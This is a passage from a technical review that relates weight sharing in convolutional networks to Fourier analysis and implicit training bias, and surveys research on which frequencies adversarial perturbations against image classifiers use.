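\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&2\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The shared layer multiplies the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 by 4, the one-cycle cosine 1, 0, −1, 0 by 2, and the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 by 0. The unshared layer turns the cosine into 4, 0, −2, 0. This output contains all three frequencies, because it is the sum of three times the cosine, half the constant signal and half the alternating signal.

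In a stack of shared layers, the factors simply multiply. Two copies of the left-hand layer multiply the constant signal by 16 and the cosine by 4. If the network ends in a single output with one weight per position, its end-to-end weights $\beta$ obey the same rule at each frequency:

$$|\hat\beta_u|=|\hat w_{1,u}|\,|\hat w_{2,u}|\cdots|\hat w_{L,u}|,$$

where $\hat w_{l,u}$ is the Fourier coefficient of layer $l$'s weights at frequency $u$, up to a constant that depends on how one scales the transform.

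For images, *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) gives the two-dimensional version, in which the eigenvalues are the entries of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. Tsuzuku and Sato show that with several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix that mixes the channels. For example, a layer that maps 3 channels to 32 on a 32 by 32 image is a 32,768 by 3,072 matrix. In the Fourier basis, it becomes 1,024 separate 32 by 3 matrices, one for each frequency.

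Real networks differ from those in the theory in two ways. First, most pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, which makes the matrix Toeplitz but not circulant. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the exact Fourier decomposition then no longer holds. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses the circulant matrix as an approximation to the padded one. The two differ little for small kernels. With 3 by 3 kernels on a 32 by 32 image, only the outputs at the border change, which are 124 of the 1,024 positions. The second difference, the use of nonlinear functions, matters more. ReLU turns the cosine 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, a spike that contains every frequency equally.

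The separation into frequencies also carries over to training. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses it for a full-kernel linear layer in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise. Let $\gamma_u$ be the layer's factor at frequency $u$, $S_u$ the average energy of the training images there, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. For images with an average of zero, the gradient is

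$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma_u}=2\gamma_u(\sigma^2+S_u)-2S_u.$$

Each equation involves only one frequency. During training, $\gamma_u$ converges to $S_u/(S_u+\sigma^2)$ at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2+S_u$. If $\sigma^2=1$, $\gamma_u$ converges to 0.9 for a frequency with energy 9 and to 0.5 for a frequency with energy 1, and the first converges five times as fast.

### Which separating solution gradient descent reaches

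Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared two $L$-layer linear networks on binary classification. One is fully connected, and the other has $L-1$ convolutional layers with full-width kernels, followed by a fully connected output layer. Neither network has locality, so the comparison isolates weight sharing.

Both networks can produce any $\beta$ whatsoever, so any difference must come from training. The data are separable, meaning that some $\beta$ puts every training example $x_n$ on the correct side, with $y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n>0$ for labels $y_n$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Usually infinitely many directions of $\beta$ do so. The loss in the theorems is the sum of $\exp(-y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n)$, which approaches zero only as $\beta$ grows without limit. What matters is therefore the direction in which $\beta$ grows. Gunasekar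 and colleagues found that the two networks head for the solutions of different problems:

$$\min\lVert\beta\rVert_2\;\;\text{(fully connected)},\qquad \min\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}\;\;\text{(convolutional)},$$

in both cases subject to $y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n\ge1$ for all $n$. Here $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_p=(\sum_u|\hat\beta_u|^p)^{1/p}$. The first solution is the classical support vector machine, whose boundary lies as far as possible, in $\ell_2$ distance, from the nearest training example. Depth makes no difference to it. For the convolutional network with $L=2$, the quantity to minimise is the $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients, the plain sum of their magnitudes. With more layers the exponent drops below 1, and concentrating $\hat\beta$ on a few frequencies pays off even more.

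The difference comes from how large the weights must be to produce a given $\beta$. Under this loss, gradient descent tends towards networks that meet the constraints with a small sum of squared weights over all layers. Gunasekar and colleagues scale both the Fourier transform and the convolution by $1/\sqrt N$, so this sum is the same in pixels and in frequencies. A two-layer convolutional network produces each $|\hat\beta_u|$ as a product of two magnitudes, $a$ and $b$. For a fixed product, $a^2+b^2$ is smallest when $a=b=\sqrt{|\hat\beta_u|}$, where it equals $2|\hat\beta_u|$. Summing over frequencies gives $2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$. With $L$ layers, the minimum for each frequency is $L\,|\hat\beta_u|^{2/L}$. A fully connected network doesn't have to treat the frequencies separately, and its smallest sum of squared weights is $L\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2^{2/L}$, which depends only on the length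 of $\beta$.

The theorem for convolutional networks holds for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights, provided the steps are small enough. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and the gradients settle into fixed directions, that the limiting weights classify every example correctly, and that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. For two layers, the limit is then the true minimum. For more than two, the problem has many local solutions, and the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point, which is a solution that no small permitted change improves to first order.

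Later work removed some of these assumptions. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, obtained the same $\ell_{2/L}$ result without the standard convergence assumptions, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For regression, in which the network fits numbers instead of classes, they found that training minimises a quantity between a weighted $\ell_1$ and a weighted $\ell_2$ norm, so the bias towards few frequencies can be weaker. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) covers steps of ordinary size. In a diagonal network, each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own number, which is the form that Gunasekar and colleagues' convolutional network takes after a Fourier transform. The bias has the same form as with infinitely small steps, where the solution depends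 on the initial weights, but a correction that depends on the step size and the whole path of training modifies the role of those weights.

*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the result from shifts to linear networks that share weights according to other groups of symmetries. The Fourier coefficients for these groups can be matrices, in which case the $2/L$ norm applies to their singular values. Sparsity in the matching Fourier description therefore seems to be a general effect of this kind of sharing.

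### Few frequencies, whether high or low

An example with a row of 64 pixels shows how much the two preferences differ. One candidate for $\beta$ is a unit spike, with a weight of 1 on one pixel and 0 elsewhere. Another is a cosine with 5 cycles and an amplitude of 0.177. Both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. The spike has 64 Fourier coefficients of magnitude $1/8$, which add up to 8. The cosine has only two nonzero coefficients, at 5 cycles and at its mirror frequency, each of magnitude 0.707, which add up to 1.41.

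| Network | What training favours | Spike | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | small $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers | small $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ | 8 | 1.41 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | small $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/3}$ | 64 | 2 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | small $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{1/2}$ | 512 | 2.83 |

If both candidates separated the training data equally well, training would favour neither in the fully connected network but would favour the cosine in the convolutional one, more strongly with each added layer.

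This bias favours neither high nor low frequencies. A cosine with 30 cycles has the same norms as one with 5, because the norms depend only on the magnitudes of the frequency components, not on their frequencies. Which frequencies remain depends on the training data. Suppose there are two training images, $x$ in one class and $-x$ in the other, and $x$ is three times a unit cosine with 2 cycles plus twice a unit cosine with 20 cycles. The fully connected network converges to a multiple of $x$, with both waves in the ratio 3 to 2. The two-layer convolutional network keeps only the 2-cycle wave. If the 20-cycle wave were stronger in $x$, the network would keep that one instead. Because low frequencies dominate natural images, this bias alone might well lead to low-frequency solutions, though that depends on which frequencies differ between the classes.

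The same example shows why convergence to a stationary point is a weaker guarantee. With three or more layers, the solution that uses only the 20-cycle wave is also a stationary point. It has a larger norm than the 2-cycle solution, but the theorem doesn't rule out training ending there.

Gunasekar and colleagues expect networks with nonlinear functions, max pooling and many parallel filters to have a related bias, but not exactly this one. They consider the full kernel a more significant departure from ordinary practice than the wrap-around edges.

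### Kernels between one pixel and the whole image

Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, took up the question of kernel size. They studied two-layer linear networks with a kernel of $K$ pixels and any number of channels, and asked for the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given $\beta$. With $K=1$ the answer is $2\sqrt N\lVert\beta\rVert_2$, so training has the same preference as in a fully connected network. With $K=N$ it is $2\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$, as above. In between, it has no simple formula, but they proved that it lies within these limits:

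$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{N}{K}}\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2\;\le\;\text{cost}\;\le\;2\sqrt N\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2 .$$

For a kernel of three pixels, the costs of any two vectors of equal length therefore differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt3$, about 1.73. A two-layer network with such a small kernel is only weakly biased toward sparse frequencies.

For single waves, one can work out the cost exactly from their definition. These are the values for vectors of length 1 on 64 pixels:

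| End-to-end weights | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cosine, 1 cycle | 16 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Cosine, 16 cycles | 16 | 16 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Cosine, 31 cycles | 16 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The spike always has a penalty of 16, the highest possible for a vector of length 1. The penalty on waves falls as the kernel grows, but at intermediate sizes it falls more for some waves than for others. A two-pixel kernel can add neighbouring pixels, which strengthens slow waves, or subtract them, which strengthens fast ones. Neither lowers the penalty on a wave of 16 cycles, which remains equal to the spike's. A small kernel therefore brings back a dependence on which frequencies $\beta$ contains, but it gives neighbouring frequencies similar penalties, because a filter that is narrow in pixels must be broad in frequency (the uncertainty principle).

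The number of channels makes no difference to the cost when the input has a single channel. Jagadeesan and colleagues checked this on networks with ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained two-layer networks to tell 0s from 1s on a small set of MNIST images, then added up the squared weights. With 3 by 3 kernels, the median sum was between 4.945 and 4.948 whether the network had 1, 2, 4 or 8 channels. It was about 10.6 with one-pixel kernels and 3.9 with 8 by 8 kernels, so the cost falls as kernels get larger in these nonlinear networks too.

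For colour images, which have three input channels, the full-kernel cost groups the coefficients by frequency. It takes the $\ell_2$ norm over the colours at each frequency and sums the results. Training still favours few frequencies, but once the network uses a frequency in one colour, using it in the others adds comparatively little to the total.

Jagadeesan and colleagues used a theorem by Lyu and Li (2020) to connect these costs with gradient descent. The theorem applies to a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks without biases, once the network classifies every training example correctly. But it too guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point, so the network need not reach the lowest cost.

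### The attacks against which this bias helps

A preference for one norm of $\beta$ is also a preference for robustness against one kind of perturbation. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem with an older result from robust optimisation. A perturbation $\delta$ whose $\ell_2$ length is at most $\epsilon$ changes the score of a linear network by at most $\epsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_2$. If instead every Fourier coefficient of $\delta$ has magnitude at most $\epsilon$, the change is at most $\epsilon\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$. An attacker can reach either limit. Minimising either norm, while every training example scores at least 1 for its own class, therefore gives the largest margin against the corresponding attack. The margin here is the largest $\epsilon$ at which every training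 example keeps its label.

So a fully connected linear network ends with the largest possible margin against $\ell_2$ perturbations, and a two-layer convolutional one with the largest against perturbations capped at each frequency. In the example with two training images, the numbers are:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ | 0.277 | 0.333 |
| $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ | 0.544 | 0.471 |
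| Margin, cap on $\ell_2$ length | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| Margin, cap on each frequency | 1.84 | 2.12 |

The convolutional network gains one type of robustness and loses some of the other. A cap on each frequency is a rather unusual limit, because it allows large changes to single pixels but rules out strong stripes. Changing one of 64 pixels by 1, for example, adds only $1/8$ at each frequency. The result covers only two-layer networks on their training examples, and it treats high and low frequencies alike.

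Faghri and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial separable data with more dimensions than examples. A two-layer linear convolutional network approached the largest margin, but slowly. Directly penalising $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ was faster. Networks trained for a realistic time may therefore stop well short of the limit the theorem describes.

They also built the matching attack for ordinary deep networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes its Fourier transform, sets every coefficient to magnitude $\epsilon$ while keeping its phase, and transforms back. At $\epsilon=20/255$, the attack reduced the accuracy of leading robust CIFAR-10 networks to almost zero. Most of these networks had been trained on other types of adversarial examples. On an undefended network, an attack restricted to low frequencies needed a cap of 50/255, while one restricted to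 high frequencies needed only 8/255. The linear theory does not explain this difference.

### The inputs that a convolutional stack amplifies most

Tsuzuku and Sato also used the circulant structure, to work out which small change to the input causes the largest change in a network's hidden layers, measured by $\ell_2$ length. A stack of linear convolutional layers multiplies each frequency by its own factor, so an attacker with a fixed amount of energy does best to put it all into the frequency with the largest factor. In the four-pixel example this is the constant signal, with a factor of 4. With several channels, the best input is still a single sinusoid, in the mix of colours that the layers amplify most.

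This holds for any shared weights, including random ones, whereas Gunasekar and colleagues' result concerns the end point of training. It also holds with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with batch normalisation after training, because both keep the matrix circulant. A stride greater than 1 weakens the result slightly. With a stride of 2 on an image 32 pixels wide, waves that differ by 16 cycles become indistinguishable in the layer's output, and the input that the layer amplifies most can combine several such waves. The analysis doesn't cover ReLU or max pooling.

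Because the same sinusoids stand out for every image, Tsuzuku and Sato expected one fixed pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, to work on many images. Earlier methods optimised every pixel of such a pattern using access to the network or a substitute for it. Their method chooses only a frequency, given by one number for each direction, and needs only the network's predicted labels.

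### One sinusoid added to every image

To find the most sensitive frequency, they added each sinusoid in turn to a batch of images and recorded the change rate, the share of images whose predicted class changed. They then applied the sinusoid with the highest change rate to the test images. Each pixel value could change by at most 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 30/255 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives change rates in percent, with the rate for random noise under the same limit in brackets. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, and the other three are deeper designs.

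| Dataset | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

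On both CIFAR datasets, a single striped pattern changed the predicted label for half to nearly all of the images. On MNIST it had almost no effect, except on the Wide ResNet, which random noise also disrupted badly. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that MNIST is simple and uniform enough for networks to pick out the true signal. The zeros for VGG on SVHN are odd compared with the other results, and they are weak evidence of robustness because a network that gave every image the same label would also produce them.

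The comparison with noise slightly favours the sinusoid, which is the best of several hundred, whereas the noise was not selected. A sinusoid also has about 1.5 times the energy of uniform noise with the same maximum change. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a jump from 5% to 63%. Raising a single pixel to full brightness changed almost no predictions on any dataset, which further supports the special role of sinusoids. On a 32 by 32 image, this change has up to 1 unit of energy per colour channel, compared with about 0.8 for a sinusoid of amplitude 10/255.

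For ImageNet, they used one frequency for four networks and all images:

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Sinusoid, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Optimised universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Sinusoid, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

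The plain sinusoid, which has a single frequency, changed between about two-thirds and four-fifths as many predictions as the optimised perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published earlier.

These results are compatible with Faghri and colleagues' theorem, which shows that linear convolutional networks have the best possible margin against perturbations capped at each frequency. Such a cap excludes perturbations concentrated at a single frequency. For example, a sinusoid of amplitude 10/255 on a 32 by 32 image has a Fourier coefficient about 28 times as large as the typical coefficient of uniform noise with the same pixel limit. The best margin available to a linear network can also still be small.

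Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether the sensitivity comes from the architecture or the images by running the search on a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In most cases, this network had no sensitive region of frequencies and resisted the sinusoids better than the convolutional networks did. They published the comparison as heat maps without change rates, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also can't separate the effect of weight sharing from that of locality, because a fully connected network lacks both. The algebra suggests that sharing is responsible, since a full-kernel convolution isn't local but has the same sinusoidal eigenvectors.

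LeNet and DenseNet were generally less sensitive than the other convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the two networks' max-pooling layers, which are nonlinear and mix frequencies.

On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and relatively robust to high-frequency patterns. The sensitive frequencies differed between datasets and architectures. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, had most of their energy at the sensitive frequencies, as did the optimised universal perturbations for ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato took this as evidence against the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency.

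The linear analysis predicts that single sinusoids will be effective but not which ones, because that depends on the learned kernels. It also doesn't explain why networks were sensitive to broad regions of frequencies, with hundreds effective on some datasets. Tsuzuku and Sato attributed this to locality, the fact that each kernel covers only a small patch of the input. They trained layers with 3 by 3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one sinusoid on a 32 by 32 grid, and the layers also responded strongly to sinusoids of neighbouring frequencies. A 3 by 3 kernel has only nine weights per channel to set its response at 1,024 frequencies, so the response can only vary gradually from one frequency to the next.

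## Which frequencies adversarial perturbations use: measurements since 2019

Some researchers proposed JPEG compression as a defence because they believed that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency, and JPEG discards fine detail. From 2019 onwards, several groups measured which frequencies the perturbations use, which the theory of 2018 does not determine.

### Measuring a spectrum and filtering an image

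To measure the spectrum of perturbations, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every test image. They kept the perturbations that made the network fail and averaged the magnitudes of their Fourier coefficients:

$$S_{u,v}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat\delta_{u,v}|\,\big].$$

The measured frequencies depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. For example, PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only the sign of the gradient. The sign of a low-frequency cosine is a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies, so the attack itself adds some high-frequency content.

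A network's accuracy on filtered images indicates which frequencies carry information that it can use. A low-pass filter sets all of an image's Fourier coefficients above a cut-off frequency to zero, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves edges and fine texture.

The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose an image contains a slow wave of strength 10 and a fast wave of strength 1, and a linear network has a weight of 1 on the slow wave and 3 on the fast one, for a score of 10 + 3 = 13. Filtering out the fast wave lowers the score by less than a quarter, so the network seems to rely mainly on low frequencies. But the most damaging $\ell_2$ perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights, and nine-tenths of its energy is in the fast wave. The effect of filtering out a frequency depends on the network's weight there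 multiplied by the image's strength, whereas the perturbation depends only on the weight. Natural images are weak at high frequencies, so a network can have large weights there without getting much of its score from them.

### High frequencies in CIFAR-10 networks

Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They contain more high-frequency energy than natural images do, but they also contain low frequencies. On a 32 by 32 image, a flat spectrum has 72% of its energy at frequencies with more than 8 cycles in at least one direction, because most of the available frequencies are that high.

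After adversarial training, in which a network trains on images that an attack keeps perturbing, perturbations against the network were instead concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. The architecture and dataset were the same in both cases, so the training method alone can change the spectrum a great deal.

Filtering experiments showed that both low and high frequencies contain useful information. A CIFAR-10 network that received only the lowest 15 by 15 frequencies, 22% of the total, still classified 92.4% of test images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% on low-frequency images that looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% on high-frequency images whose content was nearly invisible to people.

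Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, and a high-frequency part, which people can barely see. In eight examples, an ordinary ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong. They selected these examples, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

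They also trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on complete images. The cut-off radius is the highest frequency in the low-frequency part, in cycles per image width:

| Cut-off radius | Test accuracy, trained on the low-frequency part | Test accuracy, trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

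Guessing would give 10% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 85.6%. Low frequencies are clearly the better basis for recognising new images. With a radius of 4, about 5% of the frequencies were enough for 61.7%. The high-frequency results are harder to interpret because these networks were trained without low frequencies, and the unfamiliar content in the test images could easily have overwhelmed what they had learned. The high-pass networks of Yin and colleagues were trained and tested on the same kind of image, so they are better evidence that high frequencies help with new images.

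High frequencies also help a network memorise. Wang and colleagues trained a network with the correct labels, and after one epoch it could classify about 40% of the training images from their lowest frequencies. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network learns to use low frequencies first because they predict the labels best, and adds higher ones later to improve its accuracy.

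### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether attacks limited to low frequencies could fool ImageNet networks, including the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Such attacks would fail if adversarial perturbations were inherently high-frequency. They let the attack change only selected frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that contains only cosines. In one setting, the attack could use 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 components, or 18.3%.

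Low-frequency perturbations worked better than perturbations restricted to the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Against the defended networks, they often worked better even than unrestricted attacks. The defences combined adversarial training with filters or random changes to the image, but the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks were.

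On undefended networks, though, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker, so these networks are also vulnerable to higher frequencies. The restriction didn't strengthen the attack on CIFAR-10 either. Against an adversarially trained network, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images, and an attack limited to the lowest sixteenth of the components succeeded on 37.0%. The network's error rate without any attack was 12.9%. Low-frequency perturbations alone therefore caused many errors, although including higher frequencies caused more.

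These results show that adversarial perturbations don't have to be high-frequency, but not which frequencies an unrestricted attack would use. The low-frequency perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255, though they rarely changed what a person would say the picture showed.

### Perturbations as patterns in the data

A network may be sensitive to a faint pattern because the pattern really does help to predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, and with $f$ scaled to have an average of zero, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

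$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\;\;\text{(useful)},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0\;\;\text{(robustly useful)}.$$

If faint background stripes were slightly lighter on the left in photographs of cats and on the right in photographs of dogs, they would help a network distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary images, but an attacker could reverse the pattern with a tiny change.

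To test whether real perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, and then gave it that class as its new label. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but now had the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. The second dataset is a subset of ImageNet with broader classes:

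| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the second row, the visible content gave almost no information about the new label, so the network had to learn mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned helped it classify unperturbed photographs. The third row is a harder test because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will misclassify real dogs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still more than four times chance.

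This explanation may not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a network can't learn anything useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in their own right, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the idea that many of the patterns attacks exploit come from the data. Its main limitation for the question of frequency is that they did not measure frequencies, so these patterns could be coarse or fine.

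### The same kind of network on different datasets

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, linked adversarial perturbations to frequency by comparing datasets. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and used a pretrained network for ImageNet. They attacked each network with PGD and calculated how strongly its highest class score responded to each frequency of the perturbation.

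The response was strongest at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 but at low to middle frequencies for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Adversarial training moved it towards low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the response was already there, and adversarial training only concentrated it further. So adversarial training does not always cause the shift that Yin and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

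Attacks confined to one frequency at a time gave the same result. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was most vulnerable to high frequencies, and the adversarially trained one to low frequencies. On the larger datasets, the pattern across frequencies was similar for ordinary and adversarial training.

Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies at random during training and then tested on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on high frequencies did far worse on CIFAR-10, probably because they never saw any low frequencies. Because Maiya and colleagues removed frequencies at random, a tenth of the band remained on average and the network could still learn from all of it over time.

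Image size might explain some of the difference between datasets. Sixteen cycles across the image is the highest frequency that a 32-pixel image can hold, but only about a ninth of the maximum for a 299-pixel image. Maiya and colleagues therefore trained new networks on shrunken TinyImageNet and ImageNet pictures, and they report similar behaviour. They found the same trends with VGG-16, an older design, and with attacks under an $\ell_2$ limit.

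They conclude that the dataset determines the spectrum. Their evidence on datasets is good, but they compare a narrow range of architectures. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are both convolutional networks with small kernels and shared weights. If those properties favour certain frequencies, they would do so in both networks, and comparing the two could not reveal the effect.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

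More recent studies include vision transformers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, applied a low-pass filter to clean and attacked images and widened it step by step. Accuracy on the attacked images rose at first because the filter let through more of the picture. Beyond some point, it also let through enough of the perturbation that accuracy fell.

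For four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on filtered attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. At low frequencies, accuracy was nearly the same on clean and attacked images, so the damage came from middle and high frequencies. For three transformers, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, and it began to fall sooner than for the convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four kinds of attack.

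Filtering blurs the picture as well as the perturbation. Chen and colleagues avoided this by combining the low frequencies of the attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean original, or the other way round. The picture stays complete, so any loss of accuracy comes from the part of the perturbation that remains. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the accuracy loss in an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it in an adversarially trained one. This agrees with the spectra that Yin and colleagues measured, but Chen and colleagues report no swaps for transformers.

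Other work also finds transformers more sensitive at low frequencies. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attacks that change only the phase (the angle) of an image's Fourier coefficients. Transformers rely heavily on phase at low frequencies, and these attacks harm them more than they harm ResNets.

The dataset seems to matter for transformers too. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) measured PGD perturbations against a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet and found less reliance on high frequencies than in the corresponding CIFAR-10 model. The attack limits differed (4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), but the difference between datasets is in the same direction as in Maiya and colleagues' results.

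### What the data leave open

The dataset is therefore an important influence on the spectrum, but not the only one. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that a CIFAR-10 model that relies more on low frequencies than an ordinary model does also has perturbations more concentrated at those frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, calculated the spectrum of the gradient with respect to the input and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

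These findings are consistent if the data determine which patterns predict the class, and the network and its training determine which of those patterns it uses. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled it, so different architectures seem to learn the same patterns to different degrees. The linear theory also allows for this, because a fully connected and a convolutional network trained on the same data can use different frequencies.

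The comparison with transformers can't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because transformers share weights too and differ from convolutional networks in locality, size and much else. If the data largely explain the spectrum, how much would it change in a network trained on the same images, with the same small receptive fields but without shared weights?

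## Removing weight sharing: learned features and perturbations, 2020 to 2024

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained small networks with and without shared weights on the same images and measured the frequencies of both the learned weights and the adversarial perturbations. Caro and colleagues extended the comparison to more datasets in the 2024 journal version.

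### The hypothesis

Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify which few frequencies training favours, and it doesn't cover small kernels or nonlinear functions. Caro and colleagues proposed that small shared kernels shift this preference towards high frequencies, which they call the Implicit Fourier Regularization hypothesis.

The argument has three steps. First, weight sharing makes training favour certain frequencies, in nonlinear networks as well as linear ones. Second, shrinking the kernel moves the learned end-to-end weights $\beta$ towards high frequencies. Third, an attack exploits what the network has learned, so its perturbations $\delta$ are high-frequency too. The hypothesis applies only where high frequencies help with the task, so it leaves a role for the dataset. But it contradicts the conclusion of Maiya and colleagues that the dataset alone determines the spectrum.

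### Sixteen small networks

The four architectures cover every combination of locality and weight sharing:

| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
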